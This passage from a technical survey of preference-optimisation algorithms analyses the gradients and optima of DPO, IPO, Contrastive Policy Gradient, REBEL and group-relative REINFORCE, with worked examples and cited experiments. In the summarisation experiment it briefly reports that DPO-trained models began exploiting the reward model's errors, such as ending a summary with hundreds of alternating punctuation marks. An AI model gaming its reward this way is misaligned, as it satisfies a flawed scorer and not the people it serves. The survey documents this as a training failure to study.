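However, training adjusts the model's parameters rather than π_l itself. The gradient of π_l with respect to the parameters is π_l times the score function, and this factor of π_l cancels the 1/π_l. Both score functions then have a coefficient of the same size, βσ(−βh), which in this example falls from 0.167 to 0.024. Yan and colleagues make the same point about individual tokens in an appendix, where they say that the gradients from the chosen and rejected responses stay on the same scale. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, measured both parts of the gradient while training Pythia-2.8B, an open research model. The chosen part was larger throughout, although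 they had considered whether the rejected part might grow until it dominated.

The power π_l^(β−1) therefore describes how slowly a rejected response's contribution to the DPO gradient shrinks as its probability falls, and does not mean that parameter updates explode. In DPO the contribution shrinks only like π_l^β, whereas in an on-policy method the response's contribution to the average gradient shrinks in proportion to π_l, apart from a logarithmic term in the penalty. The score functions add a second asymmetry, because a response's own coordinate, 1 − π_θ, approaches 1 for an improbable response and 0 for a very probable one. In the example, a small DPO step lowers log π_B by 1.2 times the step size and raises log π_A by only 0.8 times the step size.

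Comparisons between DPO and reward-based training also depend on which variables one differentiates with respect to. Yan and colleagues point out that the loss of a reward model has equal and opposite derivatives with respect to the two rewards. The DPO loss has the same property with respect to the implicit rewards. A fairer comparison is with the penalised objective J, whose derivative with respect to the probability of a response is r − β log ρ − β. As that probability approaches zero, this derivative also grows, but only logarithmically, and it becomes positive, so training raises the probability again.

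In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) attribute much of DPO's instability to the same unequal derivatives. They simulated 100 responses arranged along a line, with the policy's probabilities and the true preferences following bell curves around different centres. When they drew pairs uniformly, DPO's largest updates could land far from both centres, whereas a loss with equal derivatives concentrated its updates nearer to the responses the policy tends to produce. When they drew pairs from the policy, the difference mostly disappeared. Their analysis assumes that the parameter gradients of different responses' logits are nearly orthogonal, which is doubtful for two similarly worded answers to the same prompt.

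Both groups propose giving the rejected response less influence. Flex-DPO, from Yan and colleagues, uses separate strengths for the chosen response (β_w) and the rejected one (β_l). On Chinese poem generation with β_w = 0.1, performance was best with β_l near 0.08 and declined at lower values. On two sets of mathematics problems, the share of answers with full marks rose slightly, from 29.9% to 30.1% and from 80.2% to 81.2%.

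Balanced-DPO, from Ma and colleagues, multiplies the chosen log-ratio by λ = log π_l/(log π_w + log π_l) and the rejected one by 1 − λ, so the more probable response gets the larger multiplier. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average helpfulness score rose from −0.69 with DPO to 0.78, and the harm score, where lower is better, fell from −1.94 to −4.13. This is a large improvement, but the comparison does not separate the effect of balancing from that of a smaller β. When two responses have similar log-probabilities, both multipliers are close to 1/2, and the loss is almost the same as ordinary DPO with β halved.

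### When the chosen response loses probability too

The DPO loss falls whenever h rises, and h can rise while both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster. Researchers have often observed this in practice and call it likelihood displacement. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive when it happens. With s_w and s_l for the two score functions and η for the learning rate, one small step changes the probability of the chosen response by

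Δπ_w = ηβσ(−βh) π_w (‖s_w‖² − s_w·s_l)

The chosen response therefore loses probability when the dot product s_w·s_l exceeds ‖s_w‖². This can happen only if the two responses' score functions point in similar directions and the rejected response's has the larger norm. The pair weight affects the size of the change in probability but not its sign.

In the running example ‖s_A‖² is 0.56 and s_A·s_B is −0.24, so A gains. With one free parameter per response, a step on a pair always raises the chosen response. Displacement on a single pair needs shared parameters. Suppose, then, that the policy has the same probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) but only one parameter, which sets the logit of a phrase that occurs once in A, twice in B and not at all in C. The score functions are now single numbers: 0.2 for A, 1.2 for B and −0.8 for C. DPO prefers A to B, so it lowers the parameter. With w for the learning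 rate times the pair weight, the probabilities change as follows:

| Response | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | −0.2w | −0.08w |
| B (rejected) | −1.2w | −0.24w |
| C (in no pair) | +0.8w | +0.32w |

The log-ratio gap rises by w and the loss falls, as intended. But the correct response has become less probable, and all the lost probability has gone to C, an incorrect response.

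A small step always raises h, by w‖s_w − s_l‖². The log-probability of the chosen response always rises more than that of the rejected one, or falls less. Jian and colleagues also state this for probabilities, but it does not always hold for them. If the one-parameter policy started at (0.6, 0.05, 0.35), the probability of the chosen response A would fall by 0.18w and that of the rejected response B by only 0.065w.

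When training lowers one response's logit, the softmax multiplies the probabilities of all the others by the same factor, so the responses that were already likely gain the most from this displacement. Jian and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by asking it what 11 × 12 is. They sampled 500 answers and paired five correct ones, as chosen responses, with five incorrect ones, as rejected responses. They left the model's most probable answer, which was not a preferred one, out of the pairs. DPO made the correct answers more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, but the omitted answer also became more probable.

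Yan and colleagues observed the whole process in a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. Four responses were each the correct (chosen) answer to one prompt, four others were the rejected responses, and two never appeared in a pair. The eight responses that appeared in pairs each started with a probability of 0.12. Over 2,000 passes through the data, the chosen responses gained probability and then lost it, while the rejected ones kept falling and the two unseen ones rose. Language models are usually trained on each pair only once or a few times, so this experiment exaggerates the effect.

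Their experiments with Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese and English model, give a less tidy picture. They trained it with β = 0.1 on mathematics problems, using four combinations of sources for the pairs. GPT-4 then graded the answers; before training, 44.5% earned full marks. The table shows the change in average log-probability per token:

| Source of chosen | Source of rejected | Chosen | Rejected | Full marks |
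|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The model itself | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% |
| Dataset solutions | The model itself | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% |
| The model itself | Another model | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Another model | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% |

The chosen responses lost probability only in the run that scored best. The unrounded loss of 0.0026 per token cuts the probability of a 500-token response to about a quarter, so displacement of this size is evidently compatible with improvement. Yan and colleagues put more weight on how fast the rejected responses lose probability, and this loss was smallest in the best run. But when the chosen responses were dataset solutions, the rejected ones lost nearly the same amount in both runs, and the scores still differed by 2.4 percentage points.

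Researchers also disagree about whether the loss itself causes probability to move to unseen responses. Ma and colleagues trained a small model on 20 prompts and 20 responses and withheld up to 40% of the prompt-response combinations. DPO did not noticeably inflate the probability of the withheld responses, and its average reward was 4.28 with nothing withheld and 4.71 with 40% withheld. They suspect that the problem is serious mainly in artificial tests where one response is right and all others are equally wrong. In their view, PPO's advantage on unseen responses comes from its penalty rather than from how it weights pairs. The penalty applies to whatever the policy generates, including responses that no dataset contains.

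The simplest remedy is to add a supervised term, −γ log π_w, to the loss. Yan and colleagues show that this term keeps pushing up the chosen response's probability after the DPO derivative for that response has vanished. Jian and colleagues combine supervised fine-tuning with a penalty on pairs whose rejected response has a score function with a larger norm than the chosen response's, and they report better results than DPO on reasoning and summarisation. They use this penalty because a small step cannot lower the chosen response's probability if its score function has at least as large a norm as the rejected response's. This condition is stricter than necessary, since A still gains probability in the running example, which violates it.

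If the parameters make the probabilities of two responses rise and fall together, neither remedy can raise one while lowering the other. In the one-parameter example, with the pair weight at 1/6, a supervised term with γ above 0.83 would make A more probable by raising the parameter, but B would rise faster than A.

### What the weight contributes during training

The factor σ(−βh) contains β and two ratios but no reward, so it is large for any pair the policy has not yet separated, whether the chosen response is much better or only slightly better. Wang and colleagues examined whether highly weighted pairs have the most influence on what the model finally learns.

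Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B to completion with each method and recorded the finished model's answers to a separate set of prompts. They then returned to earlier checkpoints and compared the gradient of the training loss with the gradient of a loss that would make those final answers more probable. If the dot product is positive, a training step at that checkpoint moves the model towards its final answers. For DPO it was positive throughout, as expected for supervised learning with a stable target. For PPO it stayed close to zero and slightly negative, so a typical step did not move the model towards its final answers. They interpret this as exploration, in which later discoveries replace the answers that earlier steps had promoted.

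They then divided the DPO pairs into thirds by weight. The third with the highest weights did not consistently contribute most to the final answers, so weight was a poor guide to a pair's value. They conclude that the weight works mainly as a regulariser, limiting overfitting by reducing the influence of pairs the model has already learned.

Early in the run, the chosen term moved the model towards its final answers and the rejected term moved it away from them. From about step 3,500 the rejected term also moved the model towards those answers, and after about step 5,500 the chosen term moved it away. The reversal disappeared when the researchers used prompts from the training set, which suggests that the model had begun to overfit the chosen responses.

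There are two reasons for caution about the contrast between DPO and PPO. The researchers left out batches with unusually large gradients, and including them noticeably changed the results for DPO. Their PPO models were also much weaker than their DPO models. A judge preferred the trained Pythia model's answers to the starting model's 77% of the time after DPO and 56% of the time after PPO. A PPO run that improves the model so little could produce dot products near zero without much useful exploration.

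Wang and colleagues used the change of roles to design controlled DPO, which begins with the chosen term alone and gradually shifts weight to the rejected term. With the best settings for each method, controlled DPO raised the win rate from 76.7% to 79.9% for Pythia-2.8B, from 72.1% to 87.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 67.7% to 69.5% for Llama 3 8B. Late in training, its weighting is the opposite of that in Flex-DPO, which always favours the chosen response. Both methods keep the chosen term from disappearing, as performance usually dropped when the rejected term overwhelmed it.

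### How small β can be

A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference, which it must do to improve. But a smaller β also weakens the weighting factor, the only part of the gradient that reduces updates on pairs the model has already separated. As β approaches zero, ρ^β approaches 1 for any ratio, so the factor approaches 1/2 whatever the value of h. DPO then resembles the unweighted version, which can degenerate.

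For the factor to fall from 0.5 to 0.27, h must reach 1/β. With β = 0.1, h must reach 10, which is the result of the 1% changes in the 500-token example. With β = 0.002, it must reach 500, or one unit of log-probability per token at the same length. If the chosen response's tokens are already likely, its log-probability cannot rise enough to account for half of that. In the Baichuan2-33B experiment, the model's own chosen responses had an average log-probability of −0.36 per token before training, so this average could rise by at most 0.36. The rest would have to come from the rejected response, whose log-probability can fall without limit.

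Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β for two models with 7 billion parameters. They scored them on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with another model's:

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
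| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

The best values were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 used by both models' developers. For Tulu 2, halving the best value made the model worse than before DPO. Smaller values also led to extreme changes in the probabilities of more tokens, and the researchers consider these changes a likely cause of the degeneration.

Newer evidence shows the same narrow range. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 209,000 pairs with seven values of β from 0.2 to 0.002, and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. DPO did best near β = 0.02, deteriorated sharply below that, and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. This largely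 cancels the constant multiplier β in the pair weight, which would otherwise make the updates gentler as β falls. The point of collapse probably also depends on the learning rate, which was 0.00001 in this sweep, five times the rate for the DPO baseline in the paper's main comparison.

*GAW-PO* weights the tokens of a rejected response individually to avoid pushing down the correct ones. Before training, Dutulescu and colleagues compare each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen response in the same pair and with the average gradient of chosen responses across the dataset. A token whose gradient points the same way gets a low weight, because making it less likely would also make chosen responses less likely. With these weights, performance did not collapse at any β in the sweep. The average score was highest at β = 0.002, where it reached 47.8%, compared with 39.9% before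 preference training.

Much of that stability comes from lowering the probability of rejected responses less strongly. When Dutulescu and colleagues gave every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, the average of their computed weights, the model still reached 45.7% at β = 0.002. This uniform version is Flex-DPO with β_l set to about half of β_w. Random weights reached 44.5%, so choosing the right tokens added two to three points. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours for the dataset, compared with 40 for a training run. Other losses, covered later, reduce the weight of a rejected response as its probability falls.

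## Contrastive Policy Gradient, a loss that contains IPO and the policy gradient

The pair weight in DPO contains no reward. When both responses have numerical scores, a loss can use the difference between them. *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a loss, called CoPG. It relies on the result from the first section that the penalised reward of the optimal policy is the same for every response, 0.412 for A, B and C in the running example.

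Let R(y) = r(x, y) − β log ρ(y) be the penalised reward, with ρ measured against the reference policy. CoPG takes two responses to the same prompt and squares the difference between their penalised rewards:

L = [R(y) − R(y′)]² = [r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − βh]²

Here h is the log-ratio gap of y over y′. Swapping the responses leaves L unchanged, so the pairs don't need preference labels. The loss uses the same four log-probabilities as DPO, plus a reward for each response, which can come from a reward model, a set of unit tests or any other scorer.

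### The gradient and the optimum

Only h depends on the model's parameters, and its gradient is s(y) − s(y′), the difference of the two score functions. Hence

∇L = −2β [r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − βh] [s(y) − s(y′)]

Apart from the constant factor 2β, the pair weight is the reward gap minus βh. For A and B in the example, this weight is 1 − 0.693 = 0.307, and the descent step in the logits is (0.307, −0.307, 0). CoPG also learns from ties such as B and C, which both earn 0. Training has halved B's probability and left C's unchanged, so the pair has a weight of 0.347 in B's favour.

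The main theorem is that the optimal policy π_opt is the only minimiser of the average loss. This holds for any distributions of the two responses that give positive probability to the same responses as π_ref. The average loss is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero at π_opt because R is constant there. Conversely, suppose the average loss is zero for some policy π_θ. If y and y′ are independent draws, every pair of possible responses occurs with positive probability, so R must equal the same constant c for all of them. Solving r − β log ρ = c gives π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − c)/β). The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes c and makes this policy π_opt.

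The support condition matters here as it does for DPO. If the example's dataset contains only A and B, the loss determines the ratio between their probabilities but not the probability of C. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar counterexample for a closely related loss.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" also shows that the IPO loss has no poor local minima when each response has its own logit. The same argument applies to CoPG, because the gap h is a linear function of the logits, which makes the squared loss a convex quadratic. Expected reward lacks this convexity. With two responses, only one of them rewarded, it is an S-shaped function of the logit gap, nearly flat at both ends. When responses share parameters, as they do in a real network,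 neither objective is convex.

### On-policy, the loss gives the policy gradient

If both responses come from the current policy, the average of [R(y) − R(y′)][s(y) − s(y′)] is exactly twice the gradient of J. This is the pairwise form of the policy gradient from the section on DPO's derivation. In the example, the average CoPG step is (0.258, 0.006, −0.265), which is twice the gradient (0.129, 0.003, −0.132) up to rounding.

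With two samples, CoPG matches REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), where the baseline for each of k responses is the mean penalised reward of the other k − 1. Those responses are independent of the one being scored, so the estimate stays unbiased. For example, if the model generates A, B, C and C, with penalised rewards of 0.653, 0.347, 0 and 0, their advantages are 0.538, 0.129, −0.333 and −0.333. For k = 2, the advantages are R(y₁) − R(y₂) and its negative, which gives the CoPG step for that pair. For larger k, a response's advantage is the average difference between its penalised reward and each of the others, so the RLOO sum equals the CoPG steps summed over all pairs and divided by k − 1.

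The same link appeared earlier in variational inference, which fits a simple probability distribution to a complicated one. *VarGrad* (2020) connects the leave-one-out estimator, which it traces to work from 2014 and 2019, to a loss that measures the variance of a log-ratio. CoPG has this form too, because the average squared difference between the penalised rewards of two independent draws from one distribution is twice the variance of the penalised reward.

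### With fixed rewards, the loss is IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO) because, when every label favours the same one of two responses, DPO keeps widening the gap between them, however large β is. IPO instead maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the data, minus the usual penalty. Because this probability cannot exceed 1, the penalty always has some effect.

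At the optimum of that objective, βh equals the difference between the two responses' chances of beating a response from the data. A label is a noisy observation related to this difference. Each labelled pair contributes two squared errors: one has the chosen response first and a target of 1 for βh, and the other has the rejected response first and a target of 0. Up to a constant, they combine into a single square with a target of ½:

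L_IPO = (h − 1/(2β))² = (½ − βh)²/β²

CoPG gives the IPO loss, apart from the factor 1/β², if every chosen response has a reward of 1/4 and every rejected one has a reward of −1/4, so that the reward gap is always 1/2.

In the example, IPO's weight for the pair (A, B) is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. The step therefore lowers A's logit and raises B's, even though A is the chosen and correct response. This happens because h is already 1.386, above IPO's target of 1/(2β) = 1. The next table shows how the weights change as the policy separates A from B. The DPO column includes the factor β, so only the signs are directly comparable.

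| h | CoPG, rewards 1 and 0 | IPO | DPO, A chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.189 |
| 1.386 | 0.307 | −0.193 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.134 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.060 |

For a fixed label, DPO's weight stays positive, whereas the weights in CoPG and IPO turn negative once h passes its target. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) identifies this reversal as the reason IPO keeps the policy near the reference. If two responses start at equal probability and people always prefer one of them, IPO with β = 0.5 stops raising that response's probability at 0.731, while DPO keeps raising it towards 1.

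The drawback is that IPO sets the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO strengthens the training signal for pairs with a small true reward gap and weakens it for pairs with a large one. IPO also has a different optimum from J. Suppose the reference policy generates the example's responses and people label pairs of them according to the Bradley–Terry model. A's chance of beating a response from the data is then only 0.231 higher than B's or C's. At β = 0.5, IPO ends at probabilities of (0.284, 0.358, 0.358), far from π_opt, which is (0.649, 0.176, 0.176). IPO would need β = 0.116 to reach π_opt. Values of β are therefore not comparable across the two losses.

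### Why the baseline replaces the importance ratio

When the data come from a behaviour policy μ, importance sampling recovers the true policy gradient throughout training. CoPG does not, and its average step depends on μ when the policy is not at the optimum. At π_opt, each pair's weight is zero, so changing how often each pair occurs cannot move the optimum.

This also avoids extreme weights. In the previous section's 500-token example, one importance weight was 22,000 times as large as the other, but with β = 0.1, CoPG only subtracts 1 from the reward gap. CoPG also does not need μ(y|x), which is unavailable when people wrote the responses.

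Expanding the product for two independent draws from μ gives the average step:

2 × the average of [R(y) − b] s(y) over y drawn from μ, where b is the average of R under μ

This has the form of a policy gradient with a baseline b. The baseline is necessary here because the score function no longer averages to zero off-policy, so each choice of b gives a different update. At π_opt, every R equals 0.412, so the step is (0.412 − b) times the average score function. It is zero only if b is also 0.412, which is the mean of R under μ. If y and y′ come from two different distributions, the baseline for each is the mean of R under the other's distribution.

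The next table shows the effect of a wrong baseline. The reference policy generates all the data. Training starts from that policy and follows the average update, without importance weights, until that update is zero.

| Baseline | Final probability of A | J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.447 | 0.369 |
| Expected reward of the current policy | 0.844 | 0.364 |
| Mean penalised reward under the data | 0.649 | 0.412 |

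The policy moves too little without a baseline and too far with the usual on-policy baseline. Only the last choice reaches the optimum.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study updates that multiply the score function by a weight and an advantage. They prove that such an update can vanish at the optimal policy only if it uses importance weights for whole responses or combines the KL penalty with a baseline that equals the optimal value of J at that policy. Without the penalty, only importance weights work. The argument for the penalty assumes that each action has a predictable result. This holds when a model writes text, since the next state is the text so far plus one token, but it can fail when a tool or a user replies unpredictably.

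Training on a finite dataset may not reach the optimum, even if the optimum is in the right place. Cao and colleagues bound the shortfall in J after training on n prompts by a multiple of √((1 + C)/n), where C measures how badly the data cover the policies that training could produce. C must be finite, so the data have to cover all of those policies, including poor ones. Cao and colleagues also show that if the baseline is lowered by a small constant, the data only need to cover the policy one wants to match. Lowering the baseline adds a constant multiple of s(y) to every update, which amounts to some supervised fine-tuning on the data. It also moves the optimum slightly, by an amount that shrinks as the dataset grows.

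### A bandit with three arms

Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested the baseline argument on a bandit, a problem with a single decision. Their bandit had three options (arms) with rewards 2.5, 2 and 1. The reference policy was uniform and β was 0.5, so the optimal policy is (0.705, 0.260, 0.035). They drew 10,000 pairs of arms from two distributions, (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), both of which strongly favour the worst arm. They measured regret, which is J for the optimal policy minus J for the trained policy. The uniform policy has a regret of 0.292.

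| Method | Regret during training |
|---|---|
| CoPG | Falls to zero |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | Rises |
| Policy gradient, expected reward as baseline | Falls, but stays above zero |
| IPO, labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model | Stays above zero |

The first step from the uniform policy explains the second row. All rewards are positive, so without a baseline the update promotes responses that are common in the data. The average step, summed over the two responses in a pair, is (−0.450, −0.325, 0.775), which moves towards the worst arm. The CoPG step is (0.195, 0.208, −0.403), which moves away from that arm.

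The result for IPO has another cause, which is that IPO maximises the chance of beating an arm from the data. At β = 0.5 its optimum is roughly (0.42, 0.35, 0.22), which has a regret of about 0.15, so more data would not remove it. The policy gradient with a baseline had an advantage it would lack in practice, because the researchers computed its expected reward exactly.

### Summarising with Llama 2

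The larger experiment used Llama 2 7B and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. Flet-Berliac and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries and trained a reward model on human preferences. The reward model agreed with the human label for 89.1% of training pairs and 72.8% of validation pairs. They then treated it as ground truth, using it to compute the rewards for CoPG and to relabel every pair for DPO and IPO. All three methods therefore had the same target, and none generated new training data.

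Each run made two passes over the pairs with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.000001. The researchers tried six values of β per method and chose the one with the highest final reward: 0.06 for CoPG, 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO. They then repeated the best runs and scored summaries of 1,024 validation posts every 100 steps. CoPG reached a higher reward than the other two methods, and sooner. IPO came closer to CoPG's reward than DPO did.

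CoPG worked well for β between 0.03 and 0.1. At lower values the reward collapsed, but this did not show in the validation loss, so developers have to generate and score text to detect the failure. On HH, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, CoPG achieved higher reward than DPO and IPO at a lower divergence from the reference.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues attribute DPO's result to its binary labels. They expect DPO to recover the reward only if it is trained on several rankings of the same pair. Several rankings would not be enough here, though, because the reward model always ranks the higher-scoring response first, so repeated labels would be identical.

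The experiment shows that CoPG can optimise a given score from fixed data. It is weaker evidence of the quality of the summaries, because the same reward model trained and evaluated the policies, and it disagreed with people on more than a quarter of the validation pairs. After two passes, the models showed signs of having begun to exploit the reward model's errors. In one sample, the DPO model ended a summary with hundreds of alternating question and exclamation marks. The main comparison covers one task and includes no method that trains on fresh responses, so it does not show whether CoPG on fixed data can compete with PPO or RLOO.

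### Path consistency and REBEL

The idea of penalising violations of an optimality condition predates its use in training language models. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) applied it to sequences of actions in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their objective rewards the policy's entropy, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference. They showed that at the optimum, an equation links the rewards, the log-probabilities and the values of the first and last states along any sequence, regardless of which policy chose the actions. Their algorithm, Path Consistency Learning, minimises the squared error in this equation on both new and stored data. It has to learn the state values, usually with a second network. CoPG does not, because it compares two responses to the same prompt and the unknown value cancels, as Z(x) does in DPO.

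*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same squared loss with a moving reference. In each round, it generates pairs of responses, fits their reward differences with log-ratios against the policy at the start of that round, and makes the new policy the reference. A step size η replaces 1/β. If the fit is exact, each round multiplies every response's probability by exp(ηr) and normalises, an update known as mirror descent. Replacing the full fit with a single step of Gauss–Newton, a standard least-squares algorithm, gives the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy.

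Updating the reference policy between rounds changes the policy that training converges to. In the example with η = 2, one exact round takes the reference policy to π_opt, which gives A a probability of 0.649. A second round raises that probability to 0.932, and it approaches 1 with further rounds. To stay near the original model, developers must stop early or include a penalty in the reward.

Gao and colleagues also used TL;DR, with Pythia models of three sizes. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones, and the table gives the percentage of wins:

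| Method | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed pairs | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| DPO, fresh pairs | 47.2 | 63.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| RLOO, two samples | – | – | 74.2 |
| RLOO, four samples | – | – | 77.9 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

The comparison between REBEL and DPO on fresh pairs is the most informative, because the two methods differ mainly in whether the loss uses the size of the reward gap or only its sign. At the largest model size, the figures for PPO and RLOO come from other papers, and REBEL's lead over PPO and four-sample RLOO is smaller than REBEL's standard deviation of 1.74 points.

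### Work since 2025

In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) extend the loss from pairs to groups of responses. Their method, AGRO, minimises the variance of the penalised reward over n responses. They trained Llama 3 8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with four responses per prompt. With fresh responses, AGRO's off-policy gradient performed like RLOO, as the theory predicts, and both improved test performance by about 4% over the starting model. A variant that also differentiates through the sampling distribution improved it by 7%. This variant follows the policy gradient but, because of the extra differentiation, also lowers the probability of responses whose penalised reward is far from the average.

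AGRO outperformed a policy gradient with a conventional KL penalty when the starting model had generated all the data, but the two methods did not differ significantly when half of the data came from earlier in the same run. Tang and colleagues also note that the penalty's gradient grows with the length of the response, so β should be roughly proportional to 1/length.

Others have adopted CoPG because it accepts any numerical reward. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to train with a judge model's discrete ratings as the reward, and cites faster convergence than DPO and IPO and lower memory use than PPO. Yao and colleagues note that the main training frameworks are optimised for REINFORCE-style algorithms, so CoPG and REBEL may run less efficiently on them.

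Recent methods for training models to reason also fit log-ratios to a target instead of using importance weights. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) describes a group of them that use the behaviour policy, the older policy that generated the data, as the reference in the log-ratio. Methods of this kind can still be unstable. Tang and colleagues found that training without the penalty collapsed on fixed data but not on fresh responses, and they warn that even AGRO can become unstable when the data are extremely off-policy.

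## Group-relative REINFORCE as one step on a pairwise loss

CoPG measures every response against a fixed reference policy, and REBEL updates the reference after each round of fitting. Yao and colleagues shorten each round to a single gradient step, which gives REINFORCE with the mean reward of a group of responses as its baseline. They call this update group-relative REINFORCE, and it is the core of GRPO. Their derivation allows responses from any source, whereas the usual one requires them to come from the current policy.

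### The derivation in three steps

Let π_t be the policy at step t of training. The derivation begins with a small optimisation problem around it: maximise expected reward minus τ KL(π_θ ‖ π_t). This is the objective J with the current policy as the reference and τ in place of β. Its optimum therefore has the familiar closed form, and at that optimum the quantity

a(y) = r(x, y) − τ log [π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)]

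is the same for every response.

The second step turns this condition into a loss. Take K responses to one prompt and penalise each pair whose values of a differ:

L = (1/K²) Σ_{i<j} (aᵢ − aⱼ)² / (1 + τ)²

Apart from the constants, this is the CoPG loss summed over all pairs in the group.

The third step is one gradient step on L from the point where π_θ equals π_t. Every log-ratio is zero there, so each aᵢ is simply the reward rᵢ. The gradients of the log-ratios are not zero, however, and the descent step is

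−∇L = [2τ/(1 + τ)²] × (1/K²) Σ_{i<j} (rᵢ − rⱼ) [s(yᵢ) − s(yⱼ)]

= [2τ/(1 + τ)²] × (1/K) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) s(yᵢ)

where r̄ is the mean reward of the group. The second line follows because the gaps between rᵢ and all K rewards add up to K(rᵢ − r̄). After the step, the new policy becomes the reference and the procedure starts again.

Suppose the four responses in the running example are A, B, C and C. Their mean reward is 0.25, so A has an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Without the factor that contains τ, the step in the logits is (0.1875, −0.0625, −0.125). In the pairwise form, three pairs have a reward gap of 1, and their score differences add up to (3, −1, −2). Dividing this sum by K² = 16 gives the same step.

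The strength τ affects only the length of the step, through the factor 2τ/(1 + τ)². This factor is largest at τ = 1, where it equals 0.5, so Yao and colleagues' description of a larger τ as equivalent to a smaller learning rate holds only above τ = 1. The baseline is the same as RLOO's except that the mean includes the response's own reward, which multiplies every RLOO advantage by (K − 1)/K.

An appendix extends the derivation to conversations with tools or users. The probabilities of the tool's or user's replies cancel from the log-ratios. The extension assumes that a policy can reach the exponentially weighted distribution over whole conversations. A policy generally cannot do this if the replies are random, the exception that Cao and colleagues make for penalised methods of this kind.

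### A moving reference compared with DPO's fixed one

DPO's first step is a REINFORCE step with rewards of +1 and −1. As DPO separates a pair, h grows and the pair's weight falls. Group-relative REINFORCE resets h to zero before every update, so every update is, in effect, a first step, and each pair keeps the full reward gap as its weight. For A and B in the example, that weight is 1, whereas under CoPG with the fixed reference it has fallen to 0.307.

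The methods can be arranged by how much training they do before the reference moves:

| Method | Reference | Training before the reference moves |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Starting model | The whole run, on preference labels |
| CoPG | Starting model | The whole run, on rewards |
| REBEL | Policy at the start of the round | Many steps on one round's pairs |
| Group-relative REINFORCE | Current policy | One step |

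One step moves the policy only a small part of the way to each problem's solution. With τ = 0.5 and the example's current policy as the reference, the full solution is (0.831, 0.056, 0.112). Reaching it requires A's logit to rise by 2 relative to the others. If the responses come from the original reference policy, the average step at a learning rate of 1, again without the factor in τ, raises A's relative logit by 0.24.

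The two families also differ in what the penalty limits. In DPO it limits the total distance from the starting model, and with enough data, training ends at a probability of 0.649 for A. In group-relative REINFORCE it limits only the current step, so repeated steps push A's probability towards 1, as in REBEL, unless the reward includes a separate penalty.

### A bandit in which REINFORCE picks the wrong arm

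A derivation that allows any data does not guarantee that any data will do. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a three-armed bandit in which the best arm is rare in the data. The mean reward is 0.58, and with one parameter per arm and unlimited data, each arm's logit changes at every step by its share of the data times its advantage:

| Arm | Reward | Share of data | Advantage | Change in logit |
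|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.58 | −0.174 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.22 | +0.132 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.42 | +0.042 |

Arm 2 gains three times as fast as arm 3 because it is six times as common. These changes do not depend on the current policy, so every step is the same and the policy converges to arm 2. From a uniform start with a learning rate of 1, expected reward rises from 0.6 to 0.834 after 15 steps and then falls back towards 0.8.

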